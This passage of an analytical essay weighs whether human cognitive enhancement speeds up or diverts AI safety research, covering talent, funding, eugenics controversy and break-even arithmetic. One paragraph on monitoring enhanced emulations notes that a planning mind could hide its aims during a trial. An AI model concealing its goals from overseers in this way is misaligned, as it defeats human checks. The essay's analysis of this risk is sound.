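Benson-Tilsen also thinks capabilities researchers make better use of extra talent. They can see what present systems do badly and try to fix it. They can borrow from neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and chip design, and they can combine one new training method with many kinds of network and data. A safety researcher who learns why some class of solutions fails has made progress, but that seldom gives colleagues many new things to try. More fairly clever people would therefore help capabilities research, while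 safety would benefit mostly from more extremely clever people.

If safety needs very rare people, a weak enhancement method that everyone used would be less bad than it might look, because shifting a bell curve upward has the largest proportional effect at the top. Raising everyone's IQ by half a standard deviation would make IQs of 130 and above about three times as common, but IQs of 160 and above about seven times as common. Those people would still have to choose to work on safety.

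The claim that good outcomes need more ideas directly conflicts with the claim that safety research absorbs talent badly, since both are about the size of *g*, which nobody has measured. AI tools are the nearest thing to a test, and they seem to help most with work that people can check easily, which favours capabilities research. But the tools are weakest at judgement, which enhancement is supposed to improve.

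### What enhanced people would choose to work on

Enhancement could help safety even if most enhanced people went to work for AI companies, because safety is the smaller field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people do safety research and 20,000 do capabilities research. Another 1,000 enhanced people arrive, each as productive as one existing researcher, and 900 of them choose capabilities. That field grows by 4.5%, while the 100 who choose safety make it 10% larger. The amount of safety research done before the deadline then changes by a factor of 1.10 / 1.045, an increase of about 5%. Enhancement would do harm only if fewer than one in 21 of the enhanced people chose safety, which is safety's present share of researchers in this example.

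The share could be that low for several reasons. Capabilities research pays better and has higher status than safety research, and AI companies could deliberately recruit enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen notes that young people still enter the field despite years of public warnings. Very able people may also enjoy the work because it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some clever children are drawn to AI because school or bullying has cost them their faith in other people, and says their share could be 4% or 40%. Fewer might lose that faith if they had more peers like themselves.

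On the other hand, smarter people might see the danger sooner. Benson-Tilsen compares them to someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood and is alarmed by the first thousand cases of an epidemic. Very smart people deceive themselves too, but understanding an abstract danger makes it feel concrete, and it is harder to deceive oneself about a concrete danger. AI developers can now dismiss critics as less expert. That might be harder if a large number of obviously smarter people, well informed about AI, nearly all said that nobody should build it.

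The evidence so far is against the idea that smarter people would speed up safety more than AI development. Dai observes that almost none of the world's most able people work on AI risk. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies went on building more powerful systems. People who understand the danger may still build AI if they expect a rival to do it otherwise, so enhanced researchers would need to solve the problem of competition as well as recognize it.

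Benson-Tilsen answers all such objections by arguing that if society turns extra ability into extra danger, that is a terrible fault, and fixing it will itself take more ability. Benson-Tilsen even doubts the sincerity of objectors who aren't working on the fault. That seems unfair, because someone can believe that society directs talent badly, have no idea how to change it, and reasonably prefer not to supply more talent in the meantime.

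### Growth, regulation and the calendar

Widespread enhancement would also make the world richer. Benson-Tilsen expects this to lower the risk from AI, because people have less reason to gamble on it if millions of geniuses are already curing diseases. Richer societies may also have more attention to spare for inspections and treaties. The essay's evidence is the long trend towards better health, more freedom and less war. Industrialisation may have caused that trend, but it also produced nuclear weapons and computer chips.

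In 2013, Muehlhauser came to the opposite view, treating economic growth and a shortage of philosophical skill as the two most important considerations. Muehlhauser expected powerful enhancement to spread widely and speed up the economy, and leaned, "sadly", towards thinking that a slower world has a better chance of making AI safe. Others thought faster growth would improve that chance. One commenter had let the worry that growth was harmful affect their vote in 2012, but a year later admitted to having no idea whether growth was good for the far future. The question still seems to be unsettled.

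Muehlhauser also accepted Carl Shulman's point that enhancement would make understanding more important in AI development relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge. That ought to favour safety, since a developer who understands a system is more likely to see what could go wrong. But Muehlhauser doubted the effect would be large enough to matter.

The model leaves out protection that doesn't come from research. Campaigners have to explain the danger to many people, officials need time to understand it, and governments have other problems to deal with. Enhancement would barely speed this up, because most people alive today won't be enhanced much. In 2050, the first strongly enhanced people would be in their early twenties at most, and nearly all legislators would be people alive today. If capabilities research ran 10% faster, governments with ten years to act would lose 11 months.

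Control could also fail suddenly, as it can with tax evasion or film piracy once evaders get ahead of enforcement. Enhancement might also cause a political fight that distracts governments from AI. A country that saw a rival enhancing its people and refusing to share might hurry its AI programme to keep up.

Even if enhancement sped up safety and AI development equally, it would have side effects. Bostrom imagines an accelerator that speeds up everything, which would only change the dates on which things happen. Real enhancement would leave the pace of some things unchanged. If it cut the time until advanced AI from ten years to five, and governments had a 3% chance each year of imposing a halt, the chance of a halt before advanced AI arrived would fall from 26% to 14%. If there were also a 1% chance each year of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, the chance of one happening in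 that time would fall from about 10% to 5%.

Bostrom calls a danger that builds up over time a state risk, and one that comes with a particular transition a step risk. Hurrying reduces state risks, but superintelligence is mainly a step risk, so the danger depends on how well prepared people are when it arrives. Part 1 does little to answer the point about regulation. It suggests that a wiser and richer society would negotiate better treaties, which may be true eventually, but capabilities researchers could benefit from enhancement decades before the negotiators did.

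### Enhancing minds without morals

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu objected more broadly to enhancing cognition. They argued that scientific progress gives more and more people the means to do enormous harm, that a few of them will want to do it, and that enhancement would make this worse by speeding up science. They wanted scientists to find ways of improving people's moral character first.

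To illustrate their concern, suppose one person in a million would destroy the world if they could. The chance that at least one person would do so is 0.1% if 1,000 people have the means and 63% if a million do.

Persson and Savulescu start from much the same belief as Benson-Tilsen, that it is easier to harm than to help, but reach the opposite conclusion. The difference depends on which harms people can already cause. Extra ability mostly helps those trying to prevent such harms, but it may let people cause harms they can't quite cause yet.

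Several replies question whether anyone could follow the advice to wait for moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, cite John Harris's complaint that waiting would delay progress that saves lives, and add that it would also delay moral enhancement itself. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had already argued that the science needed to improve people's morals might come from cognitive enhancement. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, thinks the moral failings that supposedly make moral enhancement necessary would also stop people from adopting it. These are good objections to waiting, but they don't show that going ahead without moral enhancement is safe.

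Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), question whether cognitive enhancement can be separated from moral enhancement. In their view, making someone a better thinker partly involves cultivating moral goods. This fits AI, because many of the people building it mean no harm, and making them kinder wouldn't correct a false belief that their system was safe. Humility and a willingness to look for their own mistakes would help more, and these traits are hard to classify as purely moral or purely intellectual.

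Raising people's IQ might not give them more wisdom or self-control. Benson-Tilsen compares humanity to a three-year-old who suddenly gets an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if it also got an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be a disaster. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay called this the strongest argument against enhancement and wished for a "WQ" test of wisdom. The commenter thought wisdom was easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence, but harder to raise with drugs or genes.

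### The reversal argument

Benson-Tilsen offers a "three-line proof" that enhancement lowers the risk from AI. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce that risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. So making people more intelligent probably would reduce it.

Bostrom and Ord (2006) made the argument in *The Reversal Test* to expose an irrational preference for the status quo. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, we ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible explanations.

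- Evolution may have found the best level already, as Algernon's law suggests. But evolution favours having descendants, not living well.
- The change itself may cost too much, as converting America to metric units might. They reply that the cost would come once, while the benefits would last.
- The losses might be larger than the gains. The gains might also be larger than anyone expects, and abler people could protect themselves from other dangers.
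- People may have no duty to create better-off people who wouldn't otherwise exist. Even so, those already alive would benefit from abler doctors and scientists.

To account for the drawbacks of change, "The Reversal Test" describes a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a gene therapy that makes up for the loss. Years later the poison begins to clear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anybody would add more poison to prevent this, so it is hard to object to the same gain in a world that was never poisoned.

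The test works less well on AI risk, because some people do think lower ability would help. Anyone who believes *k* is larger than *g* should think so. If lowering everyone's ability slowed safety research by 10% and capabilities research by 30%, safety researchers would get 29% more done before the deadline (0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29). Muehlhauser's preference for slower growth fits this view. Poisoning the water would still be a dreadful idea, since it would bring poverty and illness, but Bostrom and Ord were asking about the consequences of enhancement as a whole, while Benson-Tilsen applies their test to a single risk.

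That one risk probably rises with ability and then falls. Chimpanzees can't build AI, so they create no such danger, and a species able enough to make superintelligence safe would face little. The danger is greatest in between, where Dai's argument places humans. If so, the present level of ability is not the best one, as the reversal test implies. But a small increase in ability could raise the risk, while a large one might lower it.

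The reversal test is also weaker for large changes. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Clarke thinks, in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), that the test is useful in fewer cases than they claimed and that they missed one way of meeting its challenge. One possible answer of this sort, from Benson-Tilsen's own list, is that the institutions that control dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are, so any fast change, up or down, might disrupt them.

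### Giving enhancement only to safety researchers

If the method were available only to safety researchers, *k* would be zero. The favourable case in the table would then yield 13 years' worth of safety research instead of 11.8. The unfavourable case would yield 11 instead of 8.5, turning a loss into a gain.

Restricting a course in judgement or a better sleep schedule to safety researchers takes no effort. The funder pays for 18 people, and capabilities research gains almost nothing unless some of them change jobs. Restriction becomes hard with anything that other people would pay for. Muehlhauser thought that limiting a powerful technique to safety researchers "looks awfully hard", and could think of one exception, a technique that also carried, say, a 10% chance of cancer. People devoted to making AI safe might accept that risk when most AI developers wouldn't. In a team of 20, it would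 mean two extra cases of cancer on average, and no responsible employer could ask staff to take that risk.

Genetic methods are even harder to restrict to people who will work on safety, since no one can know what career a baby will choose. A commenter replying to Muehlhauser suggested that safety organisations could offer embryo selection as an employee benefit, in the hope that staff would raise their children to care about the problem. The children might instead choose an unrelated career or work for an AI company. Benson-Tilsen lists parents recruiting their children to a cause among the dangers of enhancement. The same parents might also be unusually overconfident and dismissive of rules, and pass those traits on.

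When weighing enhancement, Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use it, partly because choosing who deserves it would cause justified conflict. Reprogenetics can also protect children from disease, which gives the public a strong claim to it once the expensive early development is over. Open access is also the stricter test, because enhancement must then lower AI risk even though capabilities researchers can use it.

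A softer restriction would attach conditions to a subsidy. In a comment under *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, Zucco imagines a charity that offers free cognitive enhancement to people who accept moral enhancement as well. Zucco admits that someone would have to define moral improvement, and that the scheme could be paternalistic. Rich people could also avoid the condition by paying for themselves, so it would bind only those who needed the money.

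Restricted access would give a few people a lot of power. Benson-Tilsen worries about this even under open access, if the first large group to benefit forms a close community. Its members might share mistakes and check one another less, and both they and the public might trust their judgement too much. They could then persuade governments to let them build superintelligence when they were wrong about its safety. A small group chosen from one field, by people who already agree, would be more likely to share such mistakes. Wide access would also make the majority better at restraining people who misuse their abilities.

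### Whether enhanced people would keep ordinary values

Some critics think advocates of enhancement have a double standard. They say anyone terrified of machines smarter than people should also be terrified of humans with an IQ of 300 who still have an animal's appetite for status. No one can take apart a human brain or a neural network and confirm what it values. Zucco adds that people are tribal and emotional, so an enhanced person with bad aims might be worse than a misaligned AI.

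The usual reply is that humans and AI systems have different starting points. Most people care about others to some extent, and a modest change to the brain should leave that intact. Today's AI systems produce agreeable text, but pessimists think that whatever produces it may have nothing to do with caring about anyone. If so, there would be no kindness to preserve as the systems became more powerful.

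Critics reply that if a mind can become much more intelligent without losing its values, and without anyone understanding how it works, then aligning AI may be easier than the pessimists believe. Advocates who trust an enhanced human because of decades of good behaviour have to explain why they give so little weight to good behaviour in a machine.

Part of the explanation is that an enhanced human would be much easier to stop than an AI, even if the two were equally likely to have bad values. An enhanced child takes about 20 years to grow up, which gives parents and teachers time to notice if something is wrong. Each person also exists in only one copy and thinks at human speed, whereas an AI can run in thousands of copies soon after its training ends.

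How far to trust enhanced people also depends on the method and the size of the gain. A child who gained 7 points from embryo selection would be well within the ordinary human range. But nobody has met a person at seven SDs, and ordinary people might struggle to tell when someone so far outside their experience was lying or overconfident. The *Overview* stops at seven SDs because changing the process that creates humans has many risks, and going further would add to them needlessly.

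Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, suggests a precaution for brain emulations whose values might change as they became more intelligent. A project would enhance a few of them first, and a panel of unenhanced peers would study the results. If the panel found no corruption, the others would get the same enhancement. If it found corruption, the affected emulations would get no more upgrades and no part in important decisions. The panel would have to keep watching, because a mind clever enough to plan could hide its aims during a trial period. Its tests would also be unproven on minds more intelligent than any tested before. Small steps and long trials would help, but a project in a race might not have time for them.

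A safety team could copy much of this for a drug or a brain implant. Two volunteers could try it for a year while colleagues who weren't using it reviewed their work and conduct, and everyone could agree beforehand on what would end the trial. With embryos, one round of the test would take about 20 years, and nobody could reverse the result.

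## When enhancement takes away from safety research

Enhancement can set safety research back even if it doesn't help the people building AI. It uses money, staff, working hours and public goodwill, some of which would otherwise have gone to safety. The loss depends on where a project gets these resources, so two equally promising projects can take very different amounts from safety research.

### Money that would have paid for safety research

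A dollar spent on enhancement is a loss to safety research only if the funder would otherwise have spent it there. TsviBT lists venture capital, other private capital, philanthropy and government as possible sources of money for enhancement. An investor who puts $1 million into a fertility company wants a return and would probably invest in another one if that company turned the money away, so safety research loses nothing. A philanthropist who worries about AI, however, pays for both kinds of work from the same budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which ran the 2026 grant round for enhancement, also supports AI safety groups, so it could have given that money to safety research instead.

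Unfortunately, enhancement probably needs donors more than investors. Companies are developing brain implants to treat paralysis and blindness, and researchers are working on stem-cell transplants for Parkinson's disease, regardless of any interest in enhancement. Benson-Tilsen suggests looking at the gap between what medicine will produce anyway and what enhancement would need. If the gap is tiny, a donor can speed up very little, and if it is very large, a donor may not be able to close it, so the best opportunities are in between. But work that no patient needs is hard to sell, so much of it will depend on donors, and the donors most interested in it are often the ones who worry about AI.

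The loss is smaller if safety research couldn't have used the money well. In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky wrote that if a big foundation offered $100 million for making AI safe, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant. The result, he wrote, would be "a mess of false solutions". He preferred multi-year grants for young scientists who had become interested without being paid to.

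That warning is less convincing now that the field has at least 600 technical staff, some of them waiting for computing power. Someone who holds the threshold view can still accept the warning, because on that view more money would mostly buy more ideas that don't work. The warning applies at least as well to enhancement, a much smaller field in which few people can tell a serious proposal from a rewritten one.

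A funder should worry if a good safety project goes unfunded in the same year that its usual donors pay for enhancement. The funder can also ask each donor what they would otherwise have done with the money.

### People who could work on either

The *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* tries to recruit experts in brain-computer interfaces and in growing eggs from stem cells. Safety research can do without them; a specialist in growing eggs, for instance, was never likely to work on alignment. But the *Overview* also tries to recruit anyone "young and smart", and *If Anyone Builds It* asks for "skilled generalists" to map out possible approaches. Safety teams want to hire the same people. Benson-Tilsen, for example, moved from alignment to enhancement.

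Enhancement and AI safety also need some of the same skills outside the laboratory. TsviBT wants people to design rules for clinics and research groups, explain the technology in the media, organise conferences, and find out what the public fears. People who now do this work for AI policy have the right skills for it. A funder who checks only that the biologists came from biology would miss any who moved from AI policy.

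Evaluating enhancement proposals also takes up the funder's time. To judge a proposal about the chemical marks on an egg's DNA, a funder has to find outside experts and understand their advice. TsviBT, who advised on the 2026 round but was not a trained biologist, planned to rely on applicants to show their expertise through past work, clear analysis and other people's endorsements. If a grant-maker who knows AI well spends a month learning reproductive biology, they have a month less for judging safety proposals.

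Benson-Tilsen gives an example of how moving even one person can slow the work. Five researchers could all work full-time on strong enhancement, or four could do that while the fifth pesters them to take piracetam, a drug that some healthy people use in the hope of thinking better. Benson-Tilsen would "definitely" keep all five on the hard problem. The fifth person would have to speed up the other four considerably just to make up for not working on it, and piracetam is unlikely to do that.

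If 15 people were already working on strong enhancement, Benson-Tilsen thinks the 16th might do well to look for small gains instead. Each gain would help more colleagues, and the others might by then understand the brain well enough to suggest where to look.

The example compares two kinds of enhancement, but a safety team faces much the same choice. Benson-Tilsen's loose numbers imply that a team of 20 could spare one person for small gains, though perhaps not two. Even one may be too many, because alignment researchers won't discover anything about the brain along the way. It also matters who moves, since a team loses far more than a twentieth of its research if its best theorist runs the caffeine trial.

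### Hours that no budget shows

When a team tries enhancement, its members take tests, record their sleep, learn new tools and recover from side effects during hours that the budget still counts as research. Benson-Tilsen points out that 40 minutes of brain stimulation a day would be about as inconvenient as putting one's phone away and going to bed on time, which many people already fail to do.

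Imagine that ten members of the team start a 12-week trial of brain stimulation. The effects are small and slow, so the result is unclear and they add another 12 weeks. Two people drop out with headaches, leaving eight, which is too few for a clear answer, and someone proposes starting again with a different device. Each decision was reasonable, but after half a year the team knows little more than it did at the start.

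Side effects are a bigger concern with stronger methods. TsviBT thinks making an adult's brain cells more like a child's could cause mental illness. If this happened to one member of a team of 20, the team would lose a twentieth of its staff, and possibly the only person who understands some line of research.

The clearest warning that an enhancement trial is taking away from safety research is that its end date keeps getting pushed back. If the team records the hours everyone spends on the trial, including time spent talking about it, they can see the total before anyone proposes an extension.

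### An easier project in place of a hard one

Benson-Tilsen worries that weak enhancement is sometimes "a kind of off-ramp or cope" for people who found strong enhancement too difficult. They set out to raise intelligence, discover that nobody knows how, and settle for something with faint evidence of a related effect. Many eventually give up on that too.

A safety researcher who has been stuck on alignment for years could turn to enhancement because they feel unable to solve the problem themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It describes a similar temptation among researchers who hope that AI will solve alignment. People who build AI naturally turn to it when a problem seems too hard for them. But Yudkowsky and Soares also present enhancement as a way of passing the problem to someone smarter, so feeling stuck is no better a reason to choose enhancement than to choose AI.

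A researcher may leave safety research to avoid a hard problem, or because they have come to accept the threshold view and so have good reason to stop doing work they expect to fail. The part of enhancement they choose can show which reason applies. Someone who goes straight to the hardest question, which changes would raise general intelligence at all, is probably not avoiding hard problems.

A project's goal can also shift to something easier after work begins. A team that set out to make researchers better at hard problems might settle for making them more alert, and then for surveying whether they feel more alert. This drift is easier to notice if the team has written down the original goal and what result would end the project.

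Political caution can have the same effect. A commenter on the *Overview* cites an interview in which a scientist who had connected two human brains said that neuroscientists avoid anything resembling "capability enhancement" and keep to safer medical research. A grant meant for enhancement might therefore fund a stroke treatment instead. That could be a good use of money, but the safety team gave up two posts to support enhancement.

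### Waiting for abler successors

Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 chapter against the idea that today's researchers should stop trying to solve alignment because only enhanced researchers can do it. He had considered both enhancement and AI at the start of his career, and chose AI mainly because he didn't expect powerful enhancement to come in time. His main, deliberately extreme example was the hope that scientists would emulate a human brain and improve the copy before anyone built an AI. He thought this order very unlikely.

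1. The computer would have to simulate every biological detail that affects thought, so it would need far more computing power than the brain itself has.
2. For years before scientists could scan a brain that finely, they would have had very detailed pictures of its circuits and would have been working out what the circuits do.
3. To make the copy smarter and keep it sane, they would need to understand how the parts of the brain produce intelligence.
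4. Anyone with that much computing power and knowledge would find it easier to build an AI.

He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but easier than enlarging a bird, and both require understanding flight.

So far he has been right that powerful AI would come before improved copies of brains. But companies built today's AI without understanding it very well, so the knowledge in steps 2 and 3 mattered less than he expected. The comparison also fits embryo selection badly. TsviBT distinguishes working out how the brain produces intelligence from copying what nature has already done. Embryo selection does the latter, so it doesn't need a theory of how the brain works.

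Yudkowsky's other doubts about human enhancement still apply. Biology is slow, regulators might forbid experiments on people, and even geniuses take years to learn a field. He also thought enhancement was worth the trouble only if it produced somebody smarter than any living human. Otherwise, the same effort might be better spent finding an extremely smart person who already exists and getting them to work on AI risk.

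He argues that if AI is much harder to build than enhanced humans, the enhanced humans will arrive first anyway, and direct work on safe AI does no harm. If AI is easier, waiting for enhanced humans "could be fatal". Waiting could help only in the "relatively small region of possibility" that remains.

An example shows why the region is small. Suppose enhanced researchers will start work in 2050, and that direct work on safe AI brings dangerous AI two years closer by producing ideas that other developers use.

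| Dangerous AI arrives if direct work continues | Dangerous AI arrives if direct work stops | Result of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2037 | Nobody works on safety, and the enhanced researchers are still too late |
| 2049 | 2051 | Enhanced researchers get one year instead of none |
| 2070 | 2072 | Enhanced researchers get 22 years instead of 20 |

If stopping ordinary research delays dangerous AI by two years, it determines whether enhanced researchers get any time at all only if that AI would otherwise have arrived in the two years before 2050. Even then, one year of enhanced research would have to be worth more than the 23 years of ordinary research given up for it. If a team of 20 stopped work today, it might delay the large AI companies by only a few days, and the two-year window would shrink to those few days.

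Enhanced researchers will also need something to learn from. Yudkowsky cites the "ten-year rule", that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing symphonies at four, but his outstanding ones came 13 years later. Yudkowsky concludes that people who might make AI safe must begin training years before anyone urgently needs them. In 2011, a commenter on Dai's essay suggested that some organisation should prepare for enhanced researchers, for instance by writing better textbooks on the theory of safe AI. Present research can help enhanced researchers even if it never solves the problem. If it stops, they will have only old papers to learn from and nobody to ask about them.

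Yudkowsky also thought it was a mistake to rely entirely on safe AI, since that plan fails if safe AI takes too long. Zucco comes closer to that plan in a comment to TsviBT. He would build a safe AI first and then use it to develop enhancement faster and more safely than people could, while putting some money into enhancement in the meantime as a hedge. This order is sensible if present researchers can make AI safe, but hopeless if the threshold view is right.

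Yudkowsky now favours enhancement, but he hasn't adopted the strategy he criticised. He wants a halt first, and waiting is much less dangerous while a halt holds. Without a halt, a funder should be suspicious of any plan that leaves the hardest step to people who don't exist yet while nobody works on it now.

### Dai's case against direct work

Dai took the opposite view in 2011, arguing that trying to build a safe AI does harm if enhancing humans is about as hard as building a dangerous AI and building a safe one is much harder. Dai reasoned that these attempts take resources from enhancement and may help dangerous AI come first.

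- Unless their secrecy is nearly perfect, their ideas and code will leak to developers who care less about safety.
- People are competitive, so an attempt to build a safe AI encourages others to build their own.
- They may build a dangerous AI by accident.
- It is hard to campaign for a delay to AI while trying to build one.

Dai also compared the odds that safe AI and human enhancement would arrive before dangerous AI. A safe AI is at least as hard to build as a dangerous one, so it starts at a disadvantage. The difficulty of enhancement doesn't depend on the difficulty of AI, so enhancement could turn out to be easier and arrive first, though the biology could also prove harder than expected.

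Even if the enhanced people arrived before dangerous AI, they would still have to build a safe one. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the objection that building safe AI probably requires many of the same advances as building dangerous AI. Enhancement could therefore speed up both, and dangerous AI would still be built first. Dai's plan included an attempt to delay AI until the enhanced researchers had grown up, and it depends heavily on that delay.

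Some of what Dai feared has happened. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting their companies, which became leading competitors in the race. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it then helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

But Dai was writing about people who meant to build a superintelligence themselves. The funder's team of 20 looks for misbehaviour in small models and is very unlikely to build one by accident. Its main risk is leaking ideas that help others build AI, which it can reduce by choosing its topics carefully. Dai suggested concentrating on subjects that help only with safety, such as metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. Decision theory, by contrast, might help anyone building an AI.

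The disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about how much direct work hastens dangerous AI. If a leading company stopped, the delay might be months or longer, and the period in which stopping helps would lengthen accordingly. Dai's argument gives a small team good reason to choose its research carefully, but little reason to give it up. The team should reconsider whether to continue if capabilities researchers use its results more than safety researchers do, or if it can't name any result it wouldn't publish.

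### The cost of public controversy

Many people associate genetic enhancement with eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Governments used eugenics to justify forced sterilisation, and the Nazis also used it to justify mass murder. If AI safety groups become known for supporting genetic enhancement, they could lose recruits, donors and political allies who have no objection to safety research.

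Effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, have argued about genetics and race for years. When TsviBT proposed enhancement on their forum in March 2026, a commenter linked to six earlier posts on the subject. Some argued for genetic enhancement, one called for the movement to condemn "race science", and one described Nazi ideas "creeping onto" the forum. The commenter also linked to two articles on the blog Reflective Altruism criticizing how the forum had handled the subject.

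The commenter, who was tired of repeating the point every six months, argued that reopening the discussion damages the movement's reputation in global health, where many members work in poor countries. The commenter said it also drives away people from groups that suffered under eugenics, including some who would have been excellent colleagues. In the commenter's view, the history of eugenics makes this happen even if nobody mentions race, and no one in the movement has the tact to avoid it.

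TsviBT replied that reprogenetics would give choices to individual parents and has nothing to do with ancestry. TsviBT opposes paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to have them. TsviBT also avoids the word "enhancement" for genetic methods because it suggests somebody has already decided which traits are better, and wants a "motivational firewall" between the hope of benefiting humanity and parents' choices, so that nobody uses that hope to pressure parents.

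Another commenter objected that inventors don't control how a technology gets used. If Bulgarians took up genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, the commenter argued, Bulgarians would probably come to see and treat Romanians as inferior. TsviBT expects enhanced children to be too varied to form a distinct group, and wants the technology to be cheap, widely available and first developed in a diverse democracy. But TsviBT admits to not having investigated this danger.

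These replies answer the charge of eugenics better than they answer the concern about reputation. TsviBT concedes that even if reprogenetics is entirely benign, a newcomer couldn't easily tell, and that explaining it would take a lot of work. That work would fall to the people who could otherwise explain the danger of AI.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who stay away, so the size of the loss is hard to estimate. TsviBT thinks the taboo is weaker than most effective altruists believe, and guesses that about 45% of the public would favour genetic choices to prevent disease and about 30% to raise intelligence. If so, most people would not favour raising intelligence, which is the use that matters here. Keeping quiet about the ethics would probably increase the loss. TsviBT thinks a project that ignored the ethics would probably fail because it would lose so much talent, money, support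 and freedom from regulation.

The harm to safety research also depends on the method of enhancement. Hardly anyone objects to coffee or a course in forecasting. Another commenter said that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project can raise people's IQ for less than $1 a point by reducing lead poisoning. TsviBT called this fantastic if true, but wants many more extremely smart people, and the gains from removing lead end once it is gone. The controversy is mostly about reprogenetics, so a safety group that supports it faces the political backlash now and gets the benefit around 2050, if at all.

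Controversy over enhancement could be most damaging to a halt on AI development, which needs support from people who agree on little else. Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It tries to keep the two issues separate. It offers to "shake hands" on a shutdown with anyone who rejects enhancement, and to argue afterwards about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised.

That is a sensible offer, but opponents have to believe it. Someone who thinks designer babies are a grave wrong may hesitate to support a halt if its best-known advocates hope to use the time to make them. A funder can keep the two causes separate by giving through different organisations with different spokespeople, and can be open that it funds both, since a hidden link would look much worse if a journalist found it. If candidates mention eugenics when they turn down a job, or officials raise it in meetings about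 AI, that is a sign the separation isn't working.

### Separate money and separate experts

Some enhancement projects take little away from safety research. Suppose a biotech investor pays a laboratory to make healthy eggs for infertile couples. The staff are reproductive biologists, no safety team takes part in trials, and no AI group endorses the work. Safety research would lose nothing if the project failed, and success would remove one of the main obstacles to repeated embryo selection, though the resulting children might still grow up to build AI.

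A safety funder can sometimes help an enhancement project without paying for it, for example by making an introduction, which takes an afternoon. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't experts in the relevant biology, but they offer to introduce funders, researchers and policymakers to one another.

The funder's own tenth always comes out of a safety budget. The other losses to safety research are easier to avoid. Outside specialists can do the enhancement work, a trial can have a fixed end date, and the team can keep people working on its hardest question throughout. Small improvements that need none of these precautions, such as an hour of training in probability, are worth making right away.

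Separation can also break down later. If the investor pulls out after five years, the laboratory may ask donors who care about AI to save it. By then the donors may know the staff and be reluctant to waste what others have spent, but their decision should still depend on what else their money could do.

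## Working out an allocation with numbers

The funder has to weigh the research the team gives up while it waits for enhancement against the extra research the team does afterwards. All the inputs are illustrative, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own.

### The break-even rule

Let *c* be the share of its output that the team gives up, *d* the delay in years, and *T* the number of years until the deadline. Let *p* be the chance that the method works, and *g* the fraction by which it then raises the team's output. While it waits, the team loses *c* × *d* years of its own work. It then has *T* − *d* years left, and in each of them it can expect to gain *p* × *g*. Enhancement pays if

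*p* · *g* · (*T* − *d*) > *c* · *d*

Suppose the team of 20 diverts a tenth of its output for six months, with a deadline three years away. It loses one researcher-year and afterwards has 2.5 years left, or 50 researcher-years. An expected gain of 2% over that time, such as a one in five chance of getting 10% more done, would make up the loss.

Longer delays require much larger gains. If a method takes ten years and the deadline is in 15, the team loses 20 researcher-years and has 100 left in which to make them up, so the method needs an expected gain of 20%. If it takes 25 years and the deadline is in 30, the team loses 50 researcher-years and again has 100 left, so the method needs an expected gain of 50%. If the deadline comes before the delay ends, no gain is large enough.

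The 11% gain that 18 researchers need to make up for two missing colleagues assumes the two never come back, whereas the rule assumes they return to research once the method works or has failed. Some methods go on costing money, such as a larger allowance for AI agents. If a method with an even chance of working took a tenth of the team's output permanently, the six-month example would require a gain of nearly 16%, compared with 4% if the loss ended after six months.

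The required gain also shrinks in proportion to *c*. A course that takes 1% of the team's output for six months needs an expected gain of only 0.2%. If the method would also benefit capabilities researchers, *g* should be the gain after allowing for the earlier deadline.

### When the deadline is uncertain

Now suppose there is a 70% chance that the deadline is three years away, a 20% chance that it is 15 years away and a 10% chance that it is 50 years away. The same rule applies, but the expected number of years left after the delay replaces *T* − *d*, and the expected number of years the team pays replaces *d*, since the team stops paying if the deadline arrives before the delay ends.

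For the ten-year method, the expected time left is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 5 years. The team pays for three years in the most likely case and ten in the others, an average of 5.1 years. The required gain is therefore 0.1 × 5.1 / 5, or about 10%.

Averaging the deadlines first would be a mistake. Their average is 10.1 years, which would leave the ten-year method about five weeks to make up for a year of the whole team's work. To do that, the team would have to become 11 times as productive.

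The 10% figure counts every researcher-year equally, which is a weakness because a team with 50 years probably needs one more researcher-year much less than a team with three. One way to allow for this is to measure gains and losses as a share of all the research the team would do before each deadline. The table shows both versions.

| Delay | Required gain, fixed deadline | Uncertain deadline, researcher-years count equally | Uncertain deadline, gains and losses count as shares |
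|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% (deadline in 3 years) | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 10 years | 20% (in 15 years) | 10% | 58% |
| 25 years | 50% (in 30 years) | 30% | 190% |

Quick methods look good either way. The case for slow ones depends heavily on how much a funder values extra research in futures that already have plenty of time, a question with no agreed answer.

At today's prices, embryo screening falls short even on the more lenient version of the calculation, which requires a 30% gain. For a team of 20, that is six more researchers' worth of work each year. The diverted $400,000 a year would pay for 1,000 screenings over 25 years. If all the resulting children had already grown up, one in 100 joined the team, and each of those got 15% more done because of the extra 7 IQ points, the screening would add only 1.5 researchers' worth of work a year.

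### The sum on the threshold view

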